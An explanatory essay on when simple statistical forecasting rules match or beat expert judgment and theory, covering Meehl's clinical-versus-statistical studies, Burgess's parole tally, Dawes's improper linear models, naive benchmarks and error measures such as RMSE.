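# When simple statistical models forecast better than experts and theory

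## What counts as a simple model, and how are forecasts compared?

People forecast by expert judgment, by reasoning from a theory of causes, or by applying an arithmetic rule to past data. Since the late 1920s social scientists, and later business forecasters, have tested these methods against each other. Very simple rules, such as adding two or three predictors or repeating last month's figure, have often matched or beaten the other methods.

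In an early contest at the University of Minnesota, the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared two ways of predicting the first-quarter grades of 162 freshmen who entered the arts college in the fall of 1939. A clerk put each student's high-school class rank and college aptitude test score into an equation derived from an earlier group of students. Five counsellors, four of them with doctorates, divided the same students among themselves and made their own predictions. They had the same two numbers, plus an interviewer's notes, a vocational interest test, a personality inventory, more aptitude tests and an eight-page form that the student had filled in. They also interviewed each student before classes began.

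The counsellors' predictions correlated .35 with the men's grades and .69 with the women's (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The clerk's correlated .45 and .70. The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book made the study famous, saw no significant difference between the methods, according to the extracts in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, later called the difference for the men significant and the women's result a tie. The journalist Tim Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, describes the result as an outright win for the formula, which is a slight overstatement. On any of these readings, the interviews and files gave the counsellors no visible advantage.

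### Three different contrasts

Sarbin compared a rule with human judgment, not a simple model with a complex one. Grove and Meehl use "clinical prediction" for any forecast in which people combine the facts of a case in their heads, whether they are doctors, parole boards or admissions committees. Mechanical prediction combines the facts by an explicit rule that always gives the same output for the same input. The rule can be very complicated, since Grove and Meehl include everything from a single cut-off on one test to pattern-recognition software. Mechanical prediction also leaves plenty of room for expertise, because someone had to know that high-school rank was worth looking up.

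How many parameters a model should have is a separate question. A parameter is a number that the forecaster has to estimate from data, such as the weight on the aptitude test. Sarbin's clerk used only fitted weights, so the study can't show whether fitting them improved the predictions. Robyn Dawes tested this in 1979 in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. Dawes used the same three predictors to predict how professors would rate their graduate students, once with fitted weights and once with equal ones. Dawes called a weighted sum "improper" when its weights were not fitted to the outcome.

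The early competitions in business forecasting also tested complexity. They compared simple smoothing, a kind of running average first developed for navy warehouses, with ARIMA, a much more elaborate family of statistical models (Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos, 2020, *Forecasting in social settings*). Both methods use only the past values of the series, so neither relies on a theory of what drives it.

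In exchange-rate studies, economists compared models that used explanatory variables from economic theory with the assumption that the rate would stay where it was. This tested causal theory against past data, but the economic models also had more parameters to estimate, so they could lose because the theory was wrong or because the estimates were poor. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's comparison of experts with simple extrapolation doesn't isolate theory either, since the experts used both human judgment and ideas about causes. People who cite Sarbin, Dawes and the exchange-rate studies together as proof that theory is useless are relying on two comparisons that didn't test theory, because only the exchange-rate studies did.

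Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, define "simple" differently. They call a method simple if the people who use the forecast can understand it, and they explicitly reject counting variables. Their definition often agrees with counting parameters. A tally of 21 facts about a prisoner, one point each, has many variables but no fitted weights, and it is easy to follow. But a forecast that splits a problem into a dozen easy pieces might be simple by their definition while needing a dozen estimates, and a two-parameter ARIMA model might confuse the managers who use it. Counting parameters is more useful for explaining forecast errors, because each estimate can be wrong.

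### The benchmarks

A benchmark is a simple forecast that a more elaborate one has to beat to show that its extra complexity helps. The example here is an invented series of six yearly sales figures: 10, 13, 12, 17, 18, 20. In the formulas below, y₁ is the first value, yₙ is the latest, n is the number of values, and h is the number of years ahead being forecast.

| Benchmark | Formula | Next year | Five years ahead |
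|---|---|---|---|
| No change | yₙ | 20 | 20 |
| Historical average | (y₁ + … + yₙ) / n | 15 | 15 |
| Constant trend | yₙ + h(yₙ − y₁) / (n − 1) | 22 | 30 |

All three methods are simple and use no theory, and people call them all "naive", yet five years out the trend forecast is double the average. The trend line here uses only the first and last points, so the four values in between don't affect it. A forecaster could also extend the percentage growth instead of the yearly amount. Sales doubled in five years, so the forecaster would then expect them to double again, to 40.

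The no-change forecast is the best possible one for a random walk, a series in which each value equals the last one plus an unpredictable shock that averages zero. If another forecast appears to beat it on such a series, the difference is luck. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, point out that stock prices and wind speeds are close to random walks.

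Equal weights do a different job: they combine several predictors of one outcome and don't extend a series. The formula is

score = z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ

where k is the number of predictors and each z is one predictor on a common scale, its distance from the average in standard deviations (the standard deviation being the usual measure of spread). Without this step a test that runs to 800 would swamp a grade average that runs to 4. The forecaster also flips the sign of any predictor that counts against the outcome, which takes some knowledge of the subject but no fitting.

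### Fitting and testing

Fitting a model means choosing the parameters that bring it closest to the existing data. It is easy to fit the data too closely to forecast well. For example, a curve with six parameters can pass exactly through all six sales figures, but when extended by one year, it gives 78.

That is overfitting, where the curve captures accidents of the past along with any real pattern. The remedy is an out-of-sample test, in which the forecaster judges the model only on data that played no part in choosing or fitting it. Sarbin's clerk met this standard because the equation was derived from data on earlier students. *Simple forecasting models*, a set of course notes from Duke University, fits a trend model to the first 80 of 100 observations and holds back the last 20. The average squared error is 0.89 on the first 80 and 1.02 on the last 20, and this modest gap suggests little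 overfitting.

Forecasters can run the test once from a fixed starting point, or roll the starting point forward and forecast again each time new data come in. Rolling gives many more forecasts to judge, but it also produces misleading charts, as Hewamalage and colleagues show. A rolling no-change forecast is the series shifted one step to the right, so on a graph it seems to track the actual values closely.

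A model that does well on held-back data can still forecast badly. A forecaster who tries a hundred models on those data and keeps the best one has started to overfit them too. And if a structural break (a lasting change in the process behind the data) comes after the test period, no way of dividing the old data will reveal it.

### Keeping score

Psychologists mostly report correlations, which measure how closely predictions and outcomes rise and fall together along a straight line. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for. For Sarbin's men, that share is about 20% for the formula and 12% for the counsellors, and the difference is Grove and Meehl's 8% improvement. But a correlation doesn't show whether predictions are too high or too low overall, so a counsellor who predicted exactly half a grade too high for every student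 would still score a perfect 1.

For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a parolee reoffends, researchers often use the hit rate, the percentage of cases that a method gets right. But a method can have a high hit rate without being useful. If 90% of parolees don't reoffend, a rule that always predicts success will be right 90% of the time, but it won't help a parole board tell which parolees are likely to reoffend. Counting only the events that a method caught is worse, because it ignores false alarms. *Can we create a `race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026) gives the example of an imaginary flood model that predicted 10 large-scale floods when only 3 occurred, and whose makers never reported the false alarms. To compare studies that use different scores, Grove and Meehl treat the difference between hit rates of 50% and 60% as about equal to the difference between correlations of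 .50 and .57.

Economists and business forecasters usually want to know how far off a forecast was. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error:

RMSE = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₘ²) / m]

where each e is an actual value minus its forecast and m is the number of forecasts. It comes in the units of the data, and the squaring makes one large miss count for more than several small ones. An RMSE of 5 means little by itself, so forecasters divide the model's RMSE by the benchmark's. A ratio below 1 means that the model wins.

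Suppose that the next three sales figures are 21, 25 and 27. The no-change forecast is 20 each time, so it misses by 1, 5 and 7. The squared errors are 1, 25 and 49, which average 25, so the RMSE is 5. The trend forecasts are 22, 24 and 26, which miss by 1 every time, for an RMSE of 1. The ratio of the trend's RMSE to the no-change RMSE is 1/5, or 0.2, so the trend forecasts are much more accurate here.

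Suppose instead that growth stops and the figures are 21, 19 and 19. The no-change forecast misses by 1 every time, the trend misses by 1, 5 and 7, and the ratio is 5. A forecaster can't tell from the first six numbers which of these futures will come, and the seventh helps little because 21 is halfway between the two forecasts.

The choice of benchmark matters as much as the choice of model. *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a textbook chapter, applies simple methods to Australian beer production, which is seasonal. The no-change forecast has an RMSE of 62.7 and the historical average 38.5. The seasonal naive method, which repeats the figure from the same quarter a year earlier, has an RMSE of 14.3. For the Dow Jones stock index, the historical average does worst (148.2), the no-change forecast does much better (62.0) and a constant trend does best (53.7).

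A model can "beat the naive forecast" and still be poor. In *IND-Eval* (2026), a test of forecasting models on industrial data, the seasonal naive method has an error score of 1 by definition, and the plain no-change forecast scores 1.217. A model that scored 1.1 would beat the no-change forecast but lose to the seasonal naive method. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) reports that every model shows much less skill against a linear regression, a stronger benchmark, than against a forecast that copies the last value, although the models keep the same order.

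Stock returns give the clearest case I know of a weak benchmark making models look good. For five large American companies, *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) reports best error ratios between 0.53 and 0.81. Each ratio divides a model's average absolute error by that of a benchmark that repeats the return from a week earlier. If returns were independent draws from a bell curve around zero, this benchmark would forecast badly, because it adds last week's noise to this week's. Always predicting a return of zero would then score about 0.71 (1/√2). The study's models beat that zero-return forecast, which assumes no change in the price, in only a minority of cases.

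## Do statistical rules beat professional judgment about individual people?

Parole boards, psychiatrists and admissions committees have to forecast what a particular person will do. In the 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Paul Meehl asked whether a formula would do this better. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, specifies that there are only a few possible outcomes and that both sides work from the same fixed data about the person. The question is then whether a rule based on past frequencies predicts more accurately than a professional who weighs the data informally.

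Whether a prisoner will break parole is a question of this kind, but Meehl thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions, such as why a patient is unhappy.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, treat statistical rules and professional judgment as two ways of combining data that someone has already gathered. Both can use the same kinds of data. A formula can include a nurse's note that a patient seems withdrawn, coded as 1 or 0, and a committee can consider a test score in its discussion.

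In a 1941 study by Wittman, which Grove and Meehl describe, psychiatrists' impressions of patients were clearly useful for prediction, but the psychiatrists combined them badly. Wittman built a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Many of the items were psychiatrists' impressions, including whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character in Freud's sense. Wittman chose the weights by judgment from earlier research, without fitting them to the patients in the study. The scale put about 81% of 343 patients in the right one of five outcome categories, while the psychiatric staff, predicting at a conference before treatment, managed about 45%. Staff also judged the outcomes afterwards, which probably raised the psychiatrists' score.

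### Burgess's parole scores

The earliest known comparison is from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess reported on 3,000 parolees, 1,000 from each of three Illinois prisons. (Meehl's book mistakenly gave the total as 1,000, and Recht repeats the figure.) Burgess listed 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age, type of offence, previous record and whether the man had ever held a job. He gave each man one point for every favourable fact and added up the points.

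The scale separated the men very well at its extremes. According to Recht, only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Prison psychiatrists had also judged the prisoners, and Recht gives the results for two of the psychiatrists. In the comparison here, a score of ten or more counts as a prediction of success.

| Method | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting violation |
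|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Tally of 21 facts | 86% | 51% |

On these figures, the tally matched or slightly beat each psychiatrist at predicting both success and failure. Grove and Meehl, who count three psychiatrists, report that they were slightly better than the tally at predicting success but far worse at predicting failure. The psychiatrists also had the advantage of leaving many cases undecided, while the tally gave an answer for everyone. Grove and Meehl saw little risk of overfitting because the sample was large, the list of facts was ready in advance, and Burgess didn't try to find the best weights.

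### Adding up the studies

By 1954 there were about 20 comparisons of statistical rules with professional judgment about individual people. Meehl counted one as a win for the clinicians, but it later turned out to be a tie because of an error in its statistics. In all the others, the formula did at least as well as the professionals.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), is the standard summary of the later evidence. It includes studies in English, from the 1920s onward, that predicted something about health or human behaviour. Each study had to report the accuracy of at least one human and one mechanical prediction for the same people. The clinicians had to have all the information that went into the rule, and in most of the studies they had more. Grove's team excluded comparisons in which only the clinicians could skip hard cases.

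That left 136 studies with 617 comparisons. Some researchers had reported hit rates and others correlations, so the team converted everything to a common scale and used each study's median difference as its result. A gap of at least 0.1 on that scale counted as a clear win. This is about the difference between hit rates of 50% and 60%, or between 90% and 95%. Recht gives the threshold as five percentage points throughout, which understates the gap needed near the middle of the range.

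The rule was clearly more accurate in 63 studies, the clinicians were clearly more accurate in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 65. (The counts in Grove and Meehl's 1996 preview of the results were 64, 8 and 64.) On average, the rule's predictions were about 10% more accurate. When Grove and colleagues analysed the data in other ways, the rule was clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of studies.

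The formula doesn't always win. In about half of the studies, the choice of method made little difference. The true share of ties is probably higher, because the team had to leave out studies that reported only that the methods didn't differ significantly. But a tie is still a good result for the formula because it is cheaper. Meehl calculated that a Veterans Administration case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

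The eight wins for clinicians had no profession or subject in common. Grove and Meehl attributed them to chance and to the clinicians' extra information. But clinicians did relatively worse when the data included an interview, so that kind of extra information seems to have done harm.

Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) repeated the exercise for counselling psychology, using only comparisons with statistical rules. In their strictest set of 48 comparisons, the statistical method was about 13% more accurate on average. Recht reports that the statistical method did better in 52% of the comparisons, about as well in 38% and worse in 10%. Clinicians did slightly better than in Grove's count, but the pattern is the same.

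*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) covers 17 studies of hiring and university admissions, with 25 separate samples. The table gives the average correlation between prediction and outcome.

| Outcome | Formula | Expert judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Advancement at work | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in training | .31 | .16 |
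| University grades | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic results | .47 | .46 |

The formulas account for more than twice as much of the variation in job performance as the experts do (about 19% against 8%, from squaring the correlations), even though the experts knew the jobs and the organisations. Kuncel and colleagues suggest that assessors may put too much weight on a candidate's personality or manner, which would also fit Grove's finding about interviews.

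These numbers somewhat overstate the formulas' advantage. Under the strictest correction for overfitting, that advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes. The expert figure in the last row of the table is also based on only 161 students. In one of that row's samples, which had 38 students, faculty ratings beat the formula by .74 to .54.

The evidence is less one-sided for medical diagnosis. Few studies have directly compared published diagnostic rules with doctors' judgment, and in those the rules have rarely done better. Usually one method rules out the disease in more patients but also misses more cases, so the better choice depends on how harmful a missed case would be compared with a false alarm.

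### The objections

The psychologist Robert Holt, a long-standing critic of Meehl's conclusion, argued that many of the studies were too poor to settle the question. Many were poor, but several of their flaws favored the clinicians. Wittman's psychiatrists had their predictions marked by colleagues, Burgess's psychiatrists could skip cases, and the clinicians in most of Grove's studies had extra information. The main flaw that favored the formulas was overfitted weights. Kuncel's correction suggests that overfitting explains part of the formulas' lead in some areas, but the experts weren't ahead in any area after the correction.

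A clinician might also accept the average result but claim to be better than average, as some surely are. Grove and Meehl reply that if only one or two in a hundred beat the formula, no clinician should assume they are among them without a track record to show it. Seniority can't replace that record. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, which pooled 75 studies of 4,607 clinicians, found that experience improved accuracy by only 0.12 standard deviations.

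A more philosophical complaint is that statistics describe groups, while each person is unique. The psychologist Gordon Allport wrote in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent's chance of reoffending is not 80% but either 0 or 100%, depending on the causes in his life. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill answered that if patients were too different to count together, doctors couldn't learn from earlier patients either.

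I think Hill's answer is right, and Grove and Meehl show why with a good example. A dictator makes you play Russian roulette once and lets you choose between a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers and a revolver with five. You would choose the one with one bullet, even though you will either live or die and there is no second round to average over.

It can be hard to choose which group's statistics to apply to a person, because everyone belongs to many groups. Grove and Meehl use Meehl as the example. One death rate applied to white men of 75, a higher one to those who also had a damaged heart valve, and a lower one to those who also walked five miles a day. Narrower groups describe the person better, but they contain fewer people, so their rates are less reliable. A clinician has the same problem and has usually seen far fewer cases.

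#### Broken legs and overrides

Meehl raised the best objection to relying on statistical rules. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the movies on Friday night, and then you learn that the professor broke a leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. You should obviously ignore the formula. Each fact like this is too rare for anyone to build into the formula, but there are many such facts, and together they might affect a lot of people.

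Grove and Meehl reply by counting how many predictions a clinician and a formula each get right. Suppose the two make yes-or-no predictions about 100 people and agree on 80. They get the same number right among those 80, and exactly one of them is right about each of the other 20. If the clinician is right about 12 of those 20, the clinician gets four more right overall than the formula. But in the studies clinicians rarely get more right than the formula, so they can't usually be right more often when the two disagree.

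The professor's broken leg is also an unusually good reason for an override, because the cast is easy to see and its effect on evening plans is obvious. A parole board that overrules a score because a prisoner seems remorseful can't be sure that the remorse is real, or that it makes much difference to reoffending.

Still, the arithmetic combines all disagreements, including many that have nothing to do with special facts. A clinician may give the ordinary facts the wrong weights, or weigh them differently from one day to the next. Clinicians may therefore be good at spotting broken legs, but their other errors hide it. Grove and Meehl admit this and add that, if so, forbidding overrides might make clinicians' predictions worse. They advise clinicians to depart from the equation only for very clear reasons. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested the idea.

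Later evidence gives some indirect support for a high bar. Psychologists can estimate the average weight a judge gives each piece of information, then check whether the judge's departures from those weights improve the predictions. Kuncel and colleagues report that people's judgments usually contain little or no useful insight beyond a weighted sum. A formula that uses a judge's average weights even tends to beat the judge, because it applies them consistently.

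*Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* (2024) is consistent with this. Therapists and a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, predicted which patients would stop injuring themselves. The model was right for 67% and the therapists for 63%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Adding the therapists' predictions to the model didn't improve its accuracy (65%). The therapists were also no more accurate when they felt more confident, which weakens the case for overriding a rule when a professional feels sure.

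Neither result is a direct test of overriding, in which a professional sees the formula's answer and decides whether to change it. Experts' intuitions deserve trust under some conditions, such as fast and clear feedback, but parole boards and admissions committees seldom have those conditions.

#### Structured judgment

Forensic psychologists have developed a compromise for predicting violence, called structured professional judgment. The clinician rates a person on a fixed list of factors that research has linked to violence, then decides informally whether the overall risk is low, moderate or high. Its advocates say it is as accurate as an actuarial score and more useful for deciding how to reduce the risk. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment* finds that the past fifteen years of meta-analyses support a more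 mixed picture than advocates of either method first proposed.

Even a clear draw would fit Meehl's results, since about half of Grove's studies were draws. The fixed list also makes structured judgment partly like a formula, because every clinician has to look at the same relevant facts. A draw between structured judgment and a score is therefore weak evidence about unaided judgment.

The more serious problem is that all of these methods can predict poorly. A common measure of accuracy is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who goes on to be violent has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of .50. Tools for predicting domestic violence, most of which use structured judgment, have an average AUC of about .60 across 50 studies after adjustment for bias.

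Unaided clinicians also predict rare and dangerous outcomes poorly. *Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score*, which presents a score for the risk of a suicide attempt, cites a 2019 meta-analysis on self-harm by Woodford and colleagues. Clinicians identified only 31% of the people who later harmed themselves, although they correctly identified 85% of those who did not. A statistical rule can be more accurate than this and still miss many of the people who need help.

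### Is the result true by definition?

Recht uses standard decision theory to argue that statistical rules beat professional judgment "almost by definition", because the way predictions are scored already determines which method is best.

Take N people. For person i the forecaster gives a prediction pᵢ, and the outcome yᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A scoring function S(p, y) gives a penalty for each prediction, and the forecaster wants the lowest average penalty:

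average penalty = (1/N) Σ S(pᵢ, yᵢ)

Now group the people by their data, so that everyone with exactly the same record x is in the same group. Since the forecaster knows nothing else about them, everyone in a group gets the same prediction, pₓ. If the group has nₓ members and a share qₓ of them have the outcome, the formula becomes:

average penalty = Σ (nₓ/N) × [qₓ S(pₓ, 1) + (1 − qₓ) S(pₓ, 0)]

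where the sum now runs over the groups. The forecaster can minimise the penalty for each group separately, and the only fact about the people that matters is qₓ, the group's rate. For yes-or-no predictions scored by hits, the best choice is whichever outcome is more common in the group. For probabilities, a usual penalty is the Brier score, (p − y)². The part in square brackets then equals

(pₓ − qₓ)² + qₓ(1 − qₓ)

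which is smallest when pₓ = qₓ. The best prediction is exactly the group's rate. Nobody knows that rate in advance, but if the future resembles the past, the past rate is a good guess.

For example, suppose 100 parolees have identical records and 30 of them will reoffend. Predicting 30% for each of them gives an average penalty of 0.21. If a psychiatrist instead predicts 10% for half of them and 50% for the other half, based on hunches unrelated to the outcome, the average prediction is still 30%, but the average penalty rises to 0.25.

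This explains why a clinician with the same data can't beat a rule that has the right rates, but it doesn't explain most of Grove's studies, in which the clinicians had more data. Suppose half of the parolees have a job waiting, and 10% of those with jobs will reoffend, compared with 50% of the rest. A psychiatrist who finds out which parolees have jobs and gives the same predictions as before, 10% for those with jobs and 50% for the others, gets a penalty of only 0.17 and beats the rule. Clinicians with more data can therefore beat the rule in principle, but studies have found that they rarely do.

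The rule in the proof also isn't the rule that anyone uses. With 21 yes-or-no facts there are more than two million possible records, and Burgess had 3,000 parolees, so nearly every group would have been empty. Burgess avoided the problem by adding up the points, which left only 22 possible totals. This puts men with very different records in the same group and treats every fact as equally important. The proof can't guarantee that such a crude shortcut will beat a psychiatrist, and it took a comparison with real cases to find out. (Why crude weights work so well is a question that Dawes's improper linear models help to answer.)

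Rules also become less accurate when the population changes. Recht warns that medical risk scores may go unchanged for decades even though they lose their value within years, whereas technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems. Kuncel and colleagues are much less worried about hiring. They know of no evidence that changes in jobs have made a formula worse than an expert, and they point out that a weighted sum still works fairly well when its weights are somewhat off.

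Both can be right, because the two uses require different things of a rule. An employer mostly needs to rank applicants, and a formula can still rank them correctly after the general level of performance has changed. A doctor who tells a patient that the risk of a heart attack is 20% needs that number to be right, and an old score can rank patients well while overstating the risk for all of them. This isn't difficult to check. Grove and Meehl suggest having a trainee or clerk count a formula's hits and misses over a few hundred cases.

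Recht's remaining complaint is about averages. A judge or a family doctor may care about benefits to a person that the score leaves out, so a rule that does best on the score can lead to worse decisions. This is a good reason to be careful about what to measure, but it doesn't show that the judge or doctor is better at predicting the agreed outcome. Meehl's conclusion about predicting that outcome has held up well.

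### When the machine also asks the questions

In Meehl's comparison, people still decided what to ask and which tests to run. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study in *Science* in which a machine also made those decisions. The company's system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests until they reached a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

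This test goes well beyond the contest Meehl proposed, because the data weren't fixed and there was no short list of possible answers. The cases were simulated, so the physicians couldn't examine anyone, but on this test they had no advantage in gathering information either. MAI-DxO relies on large language models, which have billions of fitted parameters, whereas Burgess's tally had none. Its success is therefore evidence that machines outperform unaided physicians, not that simple rules outperform complex ones.

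## Why do equal weights predict almost as well as fitted ones?

Burgess's parole tally predicted about as well as the psychiatrists, even though it gave equal weight to 21 facts that almost certainly did not all matter equally. Fitting the weights of a rule like this to past outcomes often improves its predictions very little, and sometimes makes them worse.

Dawes calls a weighted sum "proper" if the forecaster chose its weights to fit known outcomes as closely as possible. Forecasters usually do this with regression, which finds the weights that give the smallest squared error on existing data. In an improper model, the weights may instead be equal, guessed by an expert, set to imitate an expert's judgments, or random.

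### The Oregon students

In the spring of 1969, the psychology faculty at the University of Oregon rated 111 graduate students from 5 (outstanding) to 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty). Dawes tried to predict these ratings from the Graduate Record Examination score, college grade average and college selectivity in each student's application. Predictions using weights fitted to half of the sample had a correlation of .38 with the ratings of new students, while predictions using equal weights had a correlation of .48. The admissions committee's ratings, made before the students arrived, had a correlation of only .19 with the faculty's ratings.

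The committee's correlation is very uncertain. Its rating scale changed slightly from year to year, so Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students, and the true correlation could be anywhere from about −.24 to .56. Equal weights' lead over fitted ones is also uncertain, because half of the sample is only about 55 students and a gap of .10 could be due to chance.

Nobody could rate the applicants the committee rejected, which made prediction harder for every method. Someone with a poor test score usually got in because of another strength, such as excellent grades, so the admitted students differed less from each other than the applicants did.

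A dean complained that correlations of .4 and .2 were both useless, saying "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that explaining 16% of the variation is better than explaining 4%, and that there was no reason to think anyone could predict the other 84%.

### Replacing judges with copies of themselves

A university that has never recorded how its students did can't fit weights to outcomes, but it can fit them to an expert's judgments. It collects the expert's predictions for a hundred or so applicants, runs a regression to estimate them from the facts in the files, and then uses the formula in place of the expert. In 1923, Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States, suggested doing this for judges of corn.

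A formula built from a judge's predictions usually predicts better than the judge. In one study, 80 graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted the first-year grades of 90 others, and each judge's formula beat that judge in all 80 cases. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg found the same for 26 of 29 clinicians diagnosing psychiatric patients.

Dawes knew of one published exception. Loan officers at American banks looked at five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and judged which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right about 74% of the firms and their formulas about 72%. Goldberg then noticed that many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, which distort a weighted sum. After he rescaled them, 72% of the formulas beat their officers. But ranking the firms by the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of them correctly, and only 9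 of the 43 officers did better.

The obvious explanation is consistency, since the formula always applies the expert's usual weights, without the expert's occasional lapses. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), Dawes wrote "I was wrong" about his 1971 interpretation that the formula distils the expert's sound principles.

### Random weights

If the copies predict better than the expert because they preserve the expert's wisdom, formulas with arbitrary weights should do worse than the copies. Dawes had an assistant test this. The assistant coded each predictor so that a higher value predicted a higher outcome, drew a weight for it at random from a bell curve, and dropped any minus sign. The assistant made 10,000 of these formulas for each data set. Dawes and Corrigan published the results in 1974. The table shows the correlations between predictions and outcomes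 as Dawes later reported them.

| Task | Experts | Copies of experts | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis (861 patients, 11 test scores) | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Illinois students' grades, Illinois judges (90 students, 10 facts) | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| The same grades, Oregon judges | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
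| Oregon faculty ratings (111 students, 3 facts) | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
| Value of drawn ellipses (3 features) | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | – |

Random weights beat the copies of the experts in three rows and lost in two. A random formula is just as consistent as a copy, so the comparison tests only the weights. Overall, the experts' weights were no better than random ones. The experts did know whether each fact should raise or lower the prediction, and the random formulas were built using that knowledge.

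Equal weights beat random ones in every row of the table because the average of all the random formulas is the equal-weight formula, and their separate errors cancel out in the average. A reader's comment under *The robust beauty of improper linear models*, a forum post named after Dawes's article, calculates that with many unrelated predictors, a sum with random weights has a correlation of √(2/π), or about .80, with the equal-weight sum. In the table, the random formulas reach between 81% and 88% of the equal-weight correlation.

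The comparison between equal and fitted weights is much less one-sided. The second and third rows use the same 90 students, so they count as one comparison. Equal weights did modestly better in two samples and clearly worse in the largest. For the 861 patients, the fitted formula accounts for 21% of the variation in diagnoses and the equal-weight formula for 12%. Dawes attributed the regression's poorer results in the other samples to too few people per predictor, and the Illinois study had only nine per predictor.

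Even so, many people found the results hard to believe. Hogarth (2006) recounts in *On ignoring scientific evidence* that referees for *Psychological Review* rejected the paper as "premature" and that eminent listeners at a conference told Dawes the findings were impossible. Decades later, Hogarth checked five standard econometrics textbooks and found no mention of equal weights.

### The arithmetic of adding up

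The results are less mysterious once the correlation is written out. Suppose there are k standardised predictors. Let v be their average correlation with the outcome and c the average correlation between pairs of them. The correlation of their plain sum with the outcome is

r = kv / √(k + k(k − 1)c)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the predictors' correlations with the outcome, and the bottom is the standard deviation of the summed predictors. Suppose three predictors each correlate .30 with the outcome and .20 with each other. The top is 0.9 and the bottom is √4.2, or about 2.05, so r is .44, and three weak predictors have combined into a moderate one. If they correlated .50 with each other, they would partly repeat the same information, and r would be only .37. With ten predictors that correlated .30 with the outcome and .20 with each other, r would be .57.

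Suppose predictor X correlates .40 with the outcome, predictor Y correlates .20, and the two are uncorrelated with each other. The best formula is 2X + Y, which correlates .45 with the outcome. Equal weights give .42, and even reversing the weights to X + 2Y gives .36.

The backwards formula does so well because the two sums are very similar. Each has a variance of 1² + 2² = 5. Their covariance, which measures how much they vary together, is (1 × 2) + (2 × 1) = 4. Dividing 4 by 5 gives a correlation of .80. If X and Y instead correlated .50 with each other, the two sums would correlate .93.

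A general rule connects these numbers. If R is the correlation that the best weights achieve, then for any other weights

correlation with the outcome = R × correlation with the best sum

This holds because the part of the outcome that the best weighted sum fails to explain is uncorrelated with every predictor, so no other weighting can explain it either. The backwards formula therefore achieves 80% of the best sum's correlation with the outcome, and equal weights achieve 95%.

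Accuracy hardly changes near the best weights, a property decision theorists call a flat maximum. The loss depends on the square of the error in a weight, so small errors barely reduce accuracy. Dawes gives the example of a single predictor whose true correlation with the outcome is .71. Using the correct value leaves an average squared error of .50. Using 1.01 or .41 instead, a mistake of .30, raises that error to .59 (Dawes rounds it to .60).

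*Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) turned this into a theorem. It states that if the true weights of k unrelated predictors are equally likely to fall anywhere between .25 and .75, setting them all to .5 reduces the share of the outcome's variation explained by less than k/96 on average. The figure should be k/48, because the average squared distance from the middle of an interval of width .5 is .5²/12, or 1/48. With three predictors, the best weights would explain about 81% of the variation, and equal weights about 6 percentage points less. That loss is still small, but few outcomes in psychology are predictable enough for any weights to explain close to 81% of their variation.

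An equally weighted sum can also predict well when the outcome isn't a weighted sum of the predictors. In the ellipse experiment, the researchers calculated each ellipse's value by multiplying its features in pairs (size by eccentricity, and so on) and adding the products. The plain sum of the three features still correlated .97 with that value. Dawes explains that a sum is a good approximation whenever a higher score on each predictor predicts a higher outcome, whatever the other scores are.

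### When equal weights fail

All this assumes that the forecaster has standardised the predictors and knows whether each one is positively or negatively related to the outcome. It also assumes that the predictors don't have strong negative correlations with each other. If X and Y correlate −.80, the sums 2X + Y and X + 2Y have a correlation of exactly zero, so if one is the best weighting, the other has no predictive value.

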